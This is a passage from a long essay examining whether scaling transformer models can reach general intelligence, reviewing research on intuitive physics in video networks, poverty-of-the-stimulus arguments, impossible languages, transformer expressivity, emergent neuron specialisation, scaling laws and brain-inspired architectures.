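where E is the prediction error. A positive score counts as correct, so guessing gives 50%.

V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys test, while untrained networks with the same design did little better than chance. Even a version trained on only 128 hours of unique video stayed above 70% on every property the researchers checked. The researchers conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. However, V-JEPA scored only 66% and 62% on two other tests. It was also close to chance on collisions and on solidity, which is one of the two expectations that the rotating screen experiment was supposed to reveal.

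The results are much worse on IntPhys 2, which has realistic lighting and moving cameras. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested four video networks on it. One had trained on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and another on more than 1.7 million hours of general video. All four scored between 50% and 54%, compared with 96% for people, so more data made almost no difference. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect the violations from the internal activity of several other networks. The classifiers were still only about 55% to 68% accurate, so these networks contained some of the relevant information but not a lot.

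Even a correct score can mislead, much as a baby's long look can. Xu and Cai checked whether a network's surprise occurred at the place and time of the violation. In one pair, the score was −0.0169 averaged over the whole prediction but +0.0691 at the violation, so averaging hid a correct reaction. In others, the overall score was right because of errors in irrelevant parts of the prediction. They compared the two measures on 150 pairs, using an early version of a network trained on children's head-camera video, and the measures disagreed on 43. But the network was right on only 44% of pairs by the overall measure and 47% by the local one, so measuring locally uncovered little hidden knowledge.

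How a network learns seems to matter as much as the data it learns from. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a different kind of network on 868 hours of children's head-camera video. The network receives one frame and a tenth of the patches from a frame less than half a second later, and it predicts the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like and the later patches show how they have moved, so the task pushes the network to represent appearance and motion separately. To find an object's outline, the researchers move one small patch of it and check which other parts the network predicts will move with it.

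On brief interactions, such as a hand pushing one object against another, this network was nearly perfect in most categories, while a version of V-JEPA trained on the same children's videos was not. The network did almost as well when trained on 132 hours of video from a single child. Aw and colleagues distinguish innate learning machinery from innate content. Their network has plenty of built-in learning machinery but no built-in facts about objects, though the researchers hand-wrote a procedure for extracting each kind of answer. The test didn't cover object permanence, which requires remembering things for longer than the network can.

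Other networks generate video, and people sometimes call them world models. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box just far enough over the edge of a table to fall and one that will stay put. The best network got both pictures right in 18.3% of pairs. Guessing would give 25%, but a network that produces the same outcome for both pictures gets zero. When the prompt stated the outcome, the best score rose to 73.7%, so the main difficulty was working out what would happen, not drawing it.

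A vision-language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did better on related pictures when it only had to answer in words. It changed its prediction on 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point, but on only 15% of equally large steps that didn't. This difference is evidence that models which learn largely from text have some grasp of physical situations, although 61% is far from reliable.

### The poverty of the stimulus

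Language is the older and better-known case for innate knowledge. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (Hao, 2025) presents Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus in a version by Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Children learn their first language either purely from data or with innate preparation for it.
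2. If they learned purely from data, they could never learn anything for which they lacked crucial evidence.
3. They do learn things for which they lack crucial evidence.
4. So they don't learn purely from data.
5. So they learn with innate preparation.

The standard example is how English speakers form questions. To turn "the dog is hungry" into a question, they move "is" to the front. A child who had heard only simple questions might infer that the first "is" always moves. But that rule turns "the dog that is barking is hungry" into "is the dog that barking is hungry?", and children hardly ever make this mistake. Chomsky thought that many children never hear a sentence that would rule out the rule. Pullum and Scholz disputed premise 3 by finding such sentences in ordinary texts.

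Language models seem to undermine premise 2, because if a program can learn some piece of grammar from data that lacks the supposedly crucial evidence, a child might too. Hao sees three problems with this objection.

Premise 1 may offer a false choice. A transformer's design favours some generalisations over others, and every child learns from data, so both kinds of learner rely on built-in biases and data. The tests also differ. Linguists ask people whether a sentence is acceptable, while researchers usually check whether a model gives the acceptable sentence of a pair a higher probability. A model can pass by treating the unacceptable sentence as less likely, without ruling it out. A learner is also likely to make the mistake about questions only if it forms them by moving words around. It isn't clear that language models do this, so their success in avoiding the mistake may show very little.

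Hao concludes that neither side can win this debate, but the third problem is at least as serious for Chomsky's side as for the other. If only some learners tend towards the wrong rule, then children must be among them for the example to show that they need innate help.

### Languages that nobody speaks

Chomsky also objects that language models learn too much. All human languages seem to build sentences from phrases inside phrases, and none has a rule that depends on, say, counting words. In his view, people can't acquire a language with such rules in the normal way, but a language model would learn it as easily as English.

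In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on about 100 million words of English and on altered versions of the same text. They shuffled the words in some versions, reversed part of each sentence in others, and in one put a marker for the verb's form exactly four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English most easily.

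Critics replied that the largest differences were the weakest evidence. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) cites the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who pointed out that the models did worst on randomly shuffled text, which isn't a language. Ten different words can come in about 3.6 million orders. If every order is equally likely, predicting the order alone adds ln(3.6 million), or about 15.1, to even a perfect learner's training penalty per sentence. English word order is far more predictable, so any learner would find the shuffled text harder. The models' results on altered languages that did have rules differed much less from their results on English, and Bowers attributes those differences to general complexity. He argued in 2025 that people and neural networks have different inductive biases, and that people need innate ones specific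 to language.

Reversing whole sentences is a cleaner test. A text has the same total probability whether it is predicted from the start or from the end, since P(a)P(b given a) equals P(b)P(a given b). A perfect predictor would therefore do equally well in both directions, so any difference in performance must come from the learner. Bolhuis and colleagues cite two studies, by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues in 2024 and Imry Ziv and colleagues in 2025, in which models handled reversed English about as well as normal English.

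*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) found the opposite with GPT-2. Its final penalty on reversed sentences was up to 2.25 times as high as on English. Wang and Ma also tested a language in which the position of "not" depends on whether the sentence has an odd or even number of words. This was clearly harder for GPT-2 than English on a small set of artificial sentences, but hardly any harder on more natural text. The LSTM, an older type of network, did about equally well on all the languages. Wang and Ma trained each network only once per language, so chance may explain some of these results. The evidence as a whole is too inconsistent to show that transformers share the human preference, and any preference they have is probably weak.

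The evidence about people is indirect as well, because nobody can raise a child on an impossible language. In a 2003 brain-imaging study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned real rules from a foreign language and invented rules based on word position. Broca's area, a region involved in grammar, became more active only as they learned the real rules.

The four-premise argument hardly depends on who is right. If a model can learn impossible languages, it lacks a human bias, which supports premise 2. But it also learns possible languages, so lacking the bias hasn't kept it from learning the languages humans can learn. A model with a weaker bias should need more data, because a learner that considers more possibilities generally needs more data to choose between them.

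### The data gap

Children usually hear fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so Llama 3's training data contained at least roughly 110,000 times as many words as a child hears by 13. The ratio is even larger for younger children, and children master most of their grammar long before 13.

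However, Llama 3 learned much more than grammar from those tokens, including facts, computer code and many other languages. The BabyLM Challenge allows a fairer comparison because it limits training text to 100 million words. In 2023 the winning models did better on its tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The best entry in 2024, GPT-BERT, chose the grammatical sentence in about 86% of pairs on a standard test, where individual people agree with the expected answer about 89% of the time. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it scored only about 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

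So a model without an innate grammar can learn most of the grammar in these tests from about as many words as a child hears. But its learning conditions differ from a child's. The text includes books and encyclopedia articles, and the 2024 entrants could train on it as many times as they liked, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers found that scores rose strongly with computation, and in 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

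Children also have other sources of information. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried roughly 2 million bytes a second. That comes to 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, about twice as much as 15 trillion tokens of four bytes each. But much of this data is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk nearly as well as sighted ones, so vision can't explain how children learn grammar from so much less language than models do. Innate training signals, such as a liking for voices, are another possible explanation.

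People often draw two conclusions from the gap without separating them. One is that a learner needs innate knowledge to acquire language, or an understanding of objects, from as little data as a child gets. The evidence from BabyLM and the head-camera experiments is mixed. Models did well on grammar and brief physical interactions, but poorly on knowledge of the world and realistic tests of object permanence. The other is that a learner needs innate knowledge to acquire the ability at all. For language, models trained on trillions of tokens are already a counterexample, at least if the ability is producing and understanding fluent text. Bolhuis and colleagues would say that such a model only imitates language, but the four-premise argument is about what a system can do, not whether it does it as people do.

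For objects, the second conclusion remains open, since no model has yet reached human-level results on IntPhys 2, however much video it was trained on. The conclusion could also be true in practice wherever data are scarce. Language models can learn from trillions of words of text, but a new scientific field may have only a few dozen papers, and a robot can't break a million cups to learn how they fall. A system that needs 100,000 times as much experience as a person might never learn such things, even if nothing in its architecture prevents it.

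## Whether training can produce the missing functions

Premise 3, that scaling won't produce a functional equivalent of C, could be true for three reasons. Perhaps no setting of a transformer's parameters would make it perform C's function. Perhaps some setting would, but training never reaches it. Or training might produce a mechanism that works on familiar inputs and fails on unfamiliar ones. People often take evidence against one of these possibilities as evidence against all three.

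### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Computer scientists can study the first possibility without training anything, by working out what a transformer could do with ideal parameters. The main constraint is the number of layers. A transformer with 96 layers puts a text of 100,000 tokens through the same 96 stages as a text of ten tokens. A longer text increases the amount of computation done in parallel, but not the number of sequential steps.

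Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time and writes down the swaps. A person working out the final order would update the arrangement after each swap, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 updates. A transformer that must answer immediately has the same fixed number of layers to work with, however many swaps there are. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, even if the circuit gets wider as the input gets longer. Tracking the cups through any number of swaps is almost certainly outside this class, though that depends on an unproven conjecture. Another likely example, from *Let Me Think!* (2025), is telling whether a chain of links connects two points in a network.

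Making the transformer wider doesn't remove the limit, because according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the width would have to grow impractically fast as inputs got longer. Adding layers does help, and it may not take many. In the network problem, a few layers could find all the points two links apart, a few more could combine those results to reach four links, and each further stage would double the distance. Ten stages cover chains of about 1,000 links, and twenty cover about a million.

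The limit applies to one model given longer and longer inputs, not to a series of growing models, because developers usually add layers when they build larger ones. Real models also accept only a fixed maximum number of tokens, such as 256,000, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. They treat inputs as arbitrarily long because the abstraction is useful.

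A model can also carry out more steps by writing them down, which researchers call chain of thought. It writes the new order of the cups after each swap and reads it before handling the next. The model makes another pass through all its layers for each token it writes, and the text serves as a memory that it keeps updating. How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can do in principle |
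|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (20 for a million tokens) | Still solve only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Keep track of any fixed set of states, such as the possible orders of five cups |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The second row comes from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, and the last two come from Merrill and Sabharwal, who show that a transformer can imitate one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. So if it can write enough tokens, a transformer could in principle carry out any programmable procedure, including a gate or a conflict monitor.

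Some functions need much less. Two layers were enough for the small transformer that learned to gate, because self-attention can go straight to the most recent item marked "store" without replaying everything before it.

### From possible to learned

These theorems are about which parameter settings exist. They apply equally to a transformer with random parameters, which can't do anything useful, because it has the same architecture as a trained one. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out suitable parameters by hand. They also modified the standard design slightly and assumed an idealised form of attention that gives equal weight to the best-matching tokens and none to the rest. Softmax only approximates this.

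Training adjusts a network in many small steps, each meant to reduce its error on the training data, and it may settle on a shortcut. In the follow-up to the gating experiment, all 20 networks could have represented a perfect gate, but only five answered every test question correctly.

A mechanism that scores perfectly may still fail outside the range of its training. A network trained on lists of at most 50 swaps incurs no penalty for getting the 51st wrong. The parameters in a proof work at any length because somebody designed them to, so researchers have to examine trained models to find out what training produces.

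### Specialised groups of neurons

Brain scans show much the same specialised networks in nearly everyone. One responds to language, another to reasoning about other people's minds, and a third, the multiple demand network, to a wide range of difficult tasks. Neuroscientists link the multiple demand network to working memory and cognitive control, so it is the most relevant to executive control. A transformer has no such specialisation before training. If similar groups of neurons form during training, specialised parts can arise without anyone building them in.

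In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues looked for such groups with a method from brain imaging. They gave ten models sentences and strings of made-up words, and picked out the 1% of units that responded most selectively to the sentences. Disabling these units severely damaged every model's language. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B mostly repeated the word "fool" with these units disabled, but still answered "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were disabled instead.

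The results for reasoning were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic and found units that mattered especially for difficult mathematics in only three of ten models. They also compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs and found units specialised for social reasoning in four of the models.

None of those models had more than 13 billion parameters, so larger ones might be more specialised. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 90 billion parameters and found no clear specialisation. Disabling the supposed reasoning or social units reduced performance no more than disabling random ones. On one mathematics test, disabling the units that had been least active lowered scores the most.

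Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that setting a unit to zero can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which may impair the network whatever the unit normally does. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have found a few units with unusually extreme activity rather than a language network.

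In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked instead for neurons that affect the answer, whether or not they are especially active. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Every problem came in two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

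The researchers then used a technique called attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron contributed to getting the right answer. A neuron's score is

(activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × effect of the neuron on the answer

Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on the original and 1 on the alternative, and each extra unit of activity raises the model's preference for the right answer by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2, or 0.4. A neuron that reacts strongly to the change but has no influence on the answer scores zero. The score is only an estimate, but it avoids the need for a separate experiment on each of more than a million neurons.

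For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured overlap as the number of neurons that two tasks shared, divided by the number that belonged to either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 within a domain and about 120 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share only about two, so the domains are far from completely separate.

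Han and colleagues checked these estimates by changing neurons' activity. While a model worked on one task, they took the neurons that mattered most for another task and set their activity to what it would have been on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, but by only 2.5 when they came from different domains. The table shows the effect of each domain's neurons, in percentage points.

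| Domain | Number of tasks | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The 25.9-point average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has the largest effect and accounts for about two-thirds of the within-domain task pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would give about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two kinds of loss wasn't statistically significant.

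The intervention also gives the model misleading information, which does more harm than just removing what the neurons contribute. In the one model where the researchers instead set the neurons to their average activity, accuracy within a domain fell by only about 2 to 8 points, though it still fell less in other domains. The separation between domains was also weaker for larger sets of neurons. With the top 5% of neurons for each task, overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap across domains.

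Tasks in the same domain use similar words, which could explain some of the overlap. The best evidence against this explanation comes from the smallest version of GPT-2, which can do most of the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. On the same 46 tasks, its neurons showed only the broad split between language and the rest, with no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. The finer division therefore seems to depend on being able to solve the problems. Scaling may have produced it, but the six newer models also differ from GPT-2 in their training data and were further trained to follow instructions.

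Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation keeps different computations from interfering with one another. It might also save energy in a brain, but a language model's training does not penalise active neurons. So a brain area's specialisation is not, by itself, good evidence that a learner needs that area built in.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looks for divisions within language by searching 11 models for parts whose removal would imitate aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. In 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, the removals produced the intended symptoms, such as broken grammar or incoherent meaning. In the other 12, the output was only scrambled. A classifier guided the search towards lesions with the right symptoms, so the study shows that such lesions exist, but not that language is neatly divided into regions.

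### Specialists without a controller

None of this shows that training produces executive control. A model could have separate components for different kinds of problem without having one that decides which to use. Each of Han's prompts poses one problem, so the model never has to hold back one kind of processing in favour of another. The researchers chose the formal reasoning tasks to match the brain's multiple demand network, but they test arithmetic, logic and code, not the ability to keep to a goal.

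To look for a controller, researchers could write prompts that contain two problems, such as a sum inside a story about a quarrel, with an instruction to solve only one. They would search for activity that depends on the instruction and determines which group of neurons affects the answer. Copying that activity from a prompt with the opposite instruction into the model's run on the original prompt should make the model switch problems. The conflict-related features that Hu found in a vision-language model are a candidate, but nobody has shown that they work across tasks. Han and colleagues examined only neurons in the feed-forward units, so they could have missed a controller that works through self-attention.

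Some language models have a built-in mechanism for choosing which components process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several feed-forward units, called experts, and a small router learns to send each token to a few of them. Seol objects that the experts all have the same structure, so their specialisation is merely quantitative. The more serious problem for executive control is that the router chooses again for every token in every such layer, and nothing in the design maintains a goal across those choices.

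Lesion experiments can also make parts look specialized when they aren't. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, an old computer chip that engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, but someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that a few of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

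Han's study is less vulnerable to this mistake because the researchers tested each set of neurons on tasks other than the one used to find it. But they could still be wrong about what a set of neurons does. For example, the same neurons might matter for arithmetic, logic and code because all three require an exact answer, and "formal reasoning" would then be a misleading name for what they do.

### Comparing activity in models and brains

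Researchers also compare a model's activity with a brain's, and some treat a close match as a sign of similar processing. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used vision networks, rather than language models, to show how this inference can mislead. The networks' activity explained about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in a part of monkey cortex that helps recognise objects. But when Muzellec and Kar reversed the test, they could not predict the activity of many of the networks' units from the monkeys' neurons. Predictions from one monkey to another worked about equally well in both directions.

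The usual one-way test can't detect this difference. If 300 of a network's 1,000 units behave like neurons in the brain, those 300 may be enough to predict the neurons well, whatever the other 700 do. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the units that match the brain are better than the others at predicting people's behaviour, which suggests that they are also more humanlike.

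Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence meaning*, found a mismatch between how language models and human brains represent sentences. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a brain scanner. Some pairs used almost the same words to describe different events, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain responses were and how similar the vectors in several models were, then correlated the two sets of similarities.

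Across all pairs of sentences, every type of model correlated positively with the brain's language areas. Among pairs with similar wording, the average correlation was −0.045 for transformers and 0.070 for a model that sorts the words by their role in the event, such as who acted and who received something.

The model with the better match used GPT-4 to label who did what, so at least one transformer can extract that information, and the result doesn't show that transformers in general can't. The correlations were also weak, and people's own ratings of sentence similarity hardly correlated with the brain data.

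The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that prediction alone can't replace causal explanation, which requires researchers to intervene in a system's parts. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* reported that Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will help explain it. For premise 3, a poor match between a model and brain activity is as inconclusive as a good one, because a functional equivalent only has to do the same job as the brain component.

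### One function, many forms

In philosophy, multiple realisability is the idea that physically different systems can perform the same function. For example, a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that mental states are also multiply realisable, so an octopus can feel pain even though its brain is very different from ours.

Evidence from the brain gives some support to the idea that training can produce missing functions. Han and colleagues cite patients who had one hemisphere removed early in life to treat epilepsy and developed close to normal abilities with the other. In some healthy people, language depends mainly on the right hemisphere rather than the left, with no apparent disadvantage. But in these cases the functions still develop in human brain tissue, presumably with much the same learning rules, so they provide little evidence that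 a transformer could do as well.

Critics reply that the form still matters because it affects what resources a function needs, how reliable it is and how well it generalises. To illustrate the difference in resources, Seol gives the example of the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter all over an image. A 3-by-3-pixel filter has nine weights, however large the image is. A layer that connects every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every pixel of an output of the same size has 100 million weights. It could learn to do exactly what the filter does, but would have to learn it separately for each position. Seol points out that convolutional networks became good at recognising images with a fraction of the data that later designs required.

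But more data can make up for missing structure. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that transformers did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but slightly better after training on 300 million.

Small differences in reliability matter in long tasks. If a learned gate works 99.9% of the time and a task needs it 1,000 times in a row, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99.99% reliability, it is about 90%. A substitute doesn't have to be perfect, though, because the brain's circuits also make errors, and a system that notices and corrects its mistakes can work with a less reliable gate.

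Generalisation is a harder problem, because it can determine whether two mechanisms have the same function. A network that has memorised every sum of two numbers below 100 gives the same answers to those sums as one that has learned to add and carry, but it can't work out 250 + 367. Han's study includes a small test of generalisation, in which models had to form the singular or plural of invented words such as "utmesition", so they were unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the researchers analysed only problems that a model had already solved, so their results can't show how often learned mechanisms fail in new situations.

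## From a missing component to a limit on scaling

Even if no larger language model will ever perform the function of some brain component, scaling could still reach AGI unless general intelligence requires that function, so the argument needs premise 4. "Scaling" must also mean the same thing in premise 3 and in the conclusion. A critic may show that one kind of scaling won't produce a function and then conclude that no kind will.

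### Four readings of "scaling alone"

Developers use computation in more ways than they did in 2020, and people disagree about which of them count as scaling. The term has at least four meanings, each of which includes everything covered by the one before it.

1. Developers train a larger network to predict more text.
2. They also use reinforcement learning, and let the model write out longer reasoning before it answers.
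3. They also surround the model with tools, memory stores and other copies of itself that work as a team.
4. Anything that more computation can buy counts, including new designs that AI systems discover by doing AI research.

The best-known measurements of scaling are about larger pretraining. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found that a simple formula fits the training penalty:

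L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty is about 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers it to about 1.81. Scaling never removes the 1.69. The formula predicts only an average over all tokens, so a network could follow the curve exactly without ever learning to hold a goal against distraction, if few tokens depend on that ability.

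Some models do badly on the Stroop and flanker tests of executive control when they answer directly, but do well when they can reason in writing or run a program. Whether scaling has succeeded for these models therefore depends on whether it includes reasoning and tools or only the pretrained network.

Tools and memory stores are the hardest to classify. A searchable database has its own structure and function, so it is a separate component, but it sits outside the network. A model can therefore lack long-term memory even though the agent built around it has one.

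The argument that a missing component limits scaling can hardly succeed if "scaling" is read in its broadest sense. If AI systems with more computing power invented a gating circuit and built it into their successors, scaling would have led to the new component, but critics would also have been right that AGI needed one. On this reading, "scaling will work" means little more than that AI research will succeed.

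### The Bitter Lesson and language models

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

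The essay counts against some candidates for C much more than others. Sutton would reject built-in knowledge of objects, because he says designers should not build in space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, whose complexity is endless. A working-memory gate contains no subject knowledge and might be one of the "meta-methods" that he does want to build in. He also warns against building in "how we think we think", which could cover a module copied from a psychologist's theory of control. But his examples are about knowledge of chess, speech and images, and he accepts that modern vision networks have convolution built in, a design that owes a good deal to early research on the visual cortex.

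Many people have cited the essay as a reason to scale up language models. Sutton is much less sure that these models are an example of its lesson. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he says that language models use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. When Patel suggests starting with a language model and then letting it learn from experience, Sutton answers that nothing in principle rules this out, but that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into it.

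His deeper complaint is that a language model has no way to find out what is right. It learns what a person would say, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. This describes pretraining well, but it fits less well when a computer checks the model's answers during training. When Patel pointed to mathematics, Sutton replied that a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computing, but has to learn the consequences of physical actions by trying them. Software is somewhere between the two. An agent that runs its code and reads the error message has acted and seen what happened, though its parameters don't usually change as a result.

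Sutton's preferred agent has four parts, each of which learns: a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception system that represents the current situation, and a model that predicts what actions will lead to. He agrees with the critics that today's language models are the wrong design, but he doesn't think designers should copy the brain's special circuits. He thinks the models lack learning that continues throughout life. He also describes the bitter lesson as an observation about one period of history, which need not hold for the next 70 years.

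### Is the human brain a bigger ape brain?

Another argument for scaling compares human brains with those of other primates. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains, with the mass expected for its number of neurons and the usual ratio of cortical neurons to neurons elsewhere. It stands out for its total number of neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts at about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan. The same paper suggests that our superior abilities might simply reflect this difference. If so, language models might likewise reach general intelligence by getting larger, without a new kind of component.

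The argument would be weaker if evolution had mainly enlarged one specialised part. The prefrontal cortex is the obvious candidate, but whether it grew disproportionately depends on the measure. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (2025) found it significantly larger and more expanded in people than in chimpanzees. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review, cites Brodmann's old estimates that it covers 29% of the surface of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus monkeys. But the review also reports that the region has only about 8% of the cortex's neurons, fewer than expected.

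*The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* similarly found nothing unusual about how neurons fill the grey matter of the prefrontal cortex. Only the back of the cortex, which handles vision, differed. The study used one brain, from a 65-year-old. A region with a large area and relatively few neurons may have more room for connections, so both sides could be partly right.

Total neuron count can't be the whole explanation either, because it matters a great deal where the extra neurons are. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion.

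The size of the change also weakens the analogy. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, whereas people have only about three times as many neurons as gorillas. If such a modest increase made so much difference, it probably acted together with something else, such as a longer childhood or the knowledge that people pass on through language. The brain's older circuits were also already in place before the increase, as in Chen and Macosko's account of the growing cortex.

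### The case for building something in

*Beyond Scaling*, the May 2026 paper that calls for an engineered executive layer, is mainly about AI agents that run on phones and other personal devices. It is a position paper and reports no experiments. Its brain analogy is about functions, not anatomy. The executive layer it proposes is software around the model that would store the plan, manage memory, choose tools and check for mistakes. If scaling includes tools and agents, adding such a layer is part of scaling, so there is less disagreement than the paper's title suggests.

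The paper also makes a concession that weakens its case for premise 3. It says that large models can often recover from loose instructions and poor planning by brute force, while the small models that fit on a phone can't. This is largely why it proposes a separate error monitor, named after the anterior cingulate cortex. The small models' weakness is a good engineering reason to add the monitor, but the concession suggests that larger models already do some of what the monitor would do.

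LeCun's alternative is more radical. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system of six modules:

- perception, which estimates the current state of the world
- a world model, which predicts what would follow from an action
- a cost module, which combines hardwired drives with learned predictions of future cost
- a short-term memory
- an actor, which looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost
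- a configurator, which adjusts the other five to the task at hand

The hardwired drives resemble Byrnes's steering subsystem, and the configurator is close to executive control. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a task into parts, which is arguably the hardest thing it has to do. V-JEPA, the video network that did well on simple tests of intuitive physics and badly on some harder ones, belongs to the same research programme. But it corresponds only to the perception and prediction modules, so we can't judge from its results how well the complete design would work.

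*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) agrees that models may plan poorly because they lack anything like prefrontal control, but proposes changing the training data instead of the architecture. Text records only what people did, while brain scans might also capture some of the processing that led them to do it. Donoso suggests using scans as an extra training signal for selected steps of reasoning. The idea is untested, scans are expensive and blurry, and Donoso works at a neurotechnology company. But the proposal shows that someone can accept premises 1 and 2 and still keep the transformer.

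Some calls for brain-inspired AI are about faster progress or greater efficiency, and so don't imply a limit on scaling. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, called for investment in research that combines neuroscience and AI to accelerate progress. The signatories included LeCun, Marblestone and the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), based on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025, lists three gaps in current AI: it can't interact with the physical world, its learning produces brittle systems, and it uses too much energy and data. An inefficient system may still be generally intelligent, so the last gap is a weak basis for premise 4, and the other two are more relevant.

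Most AI progress since 2022 has come without much help from neuroscience. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Renato Duarte writes that building intelligent machines became a separate discipline with its own aims, and that the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience. His citation analysis found that the concepts AI takes from neuroscience are mostly classical ones. Sussillo, who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, discusses the same split in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). According to the magazine, AI mostly benefits neuroscience for now, rather than the reverse, though neuroscience may still have something to offer AI in the long term.

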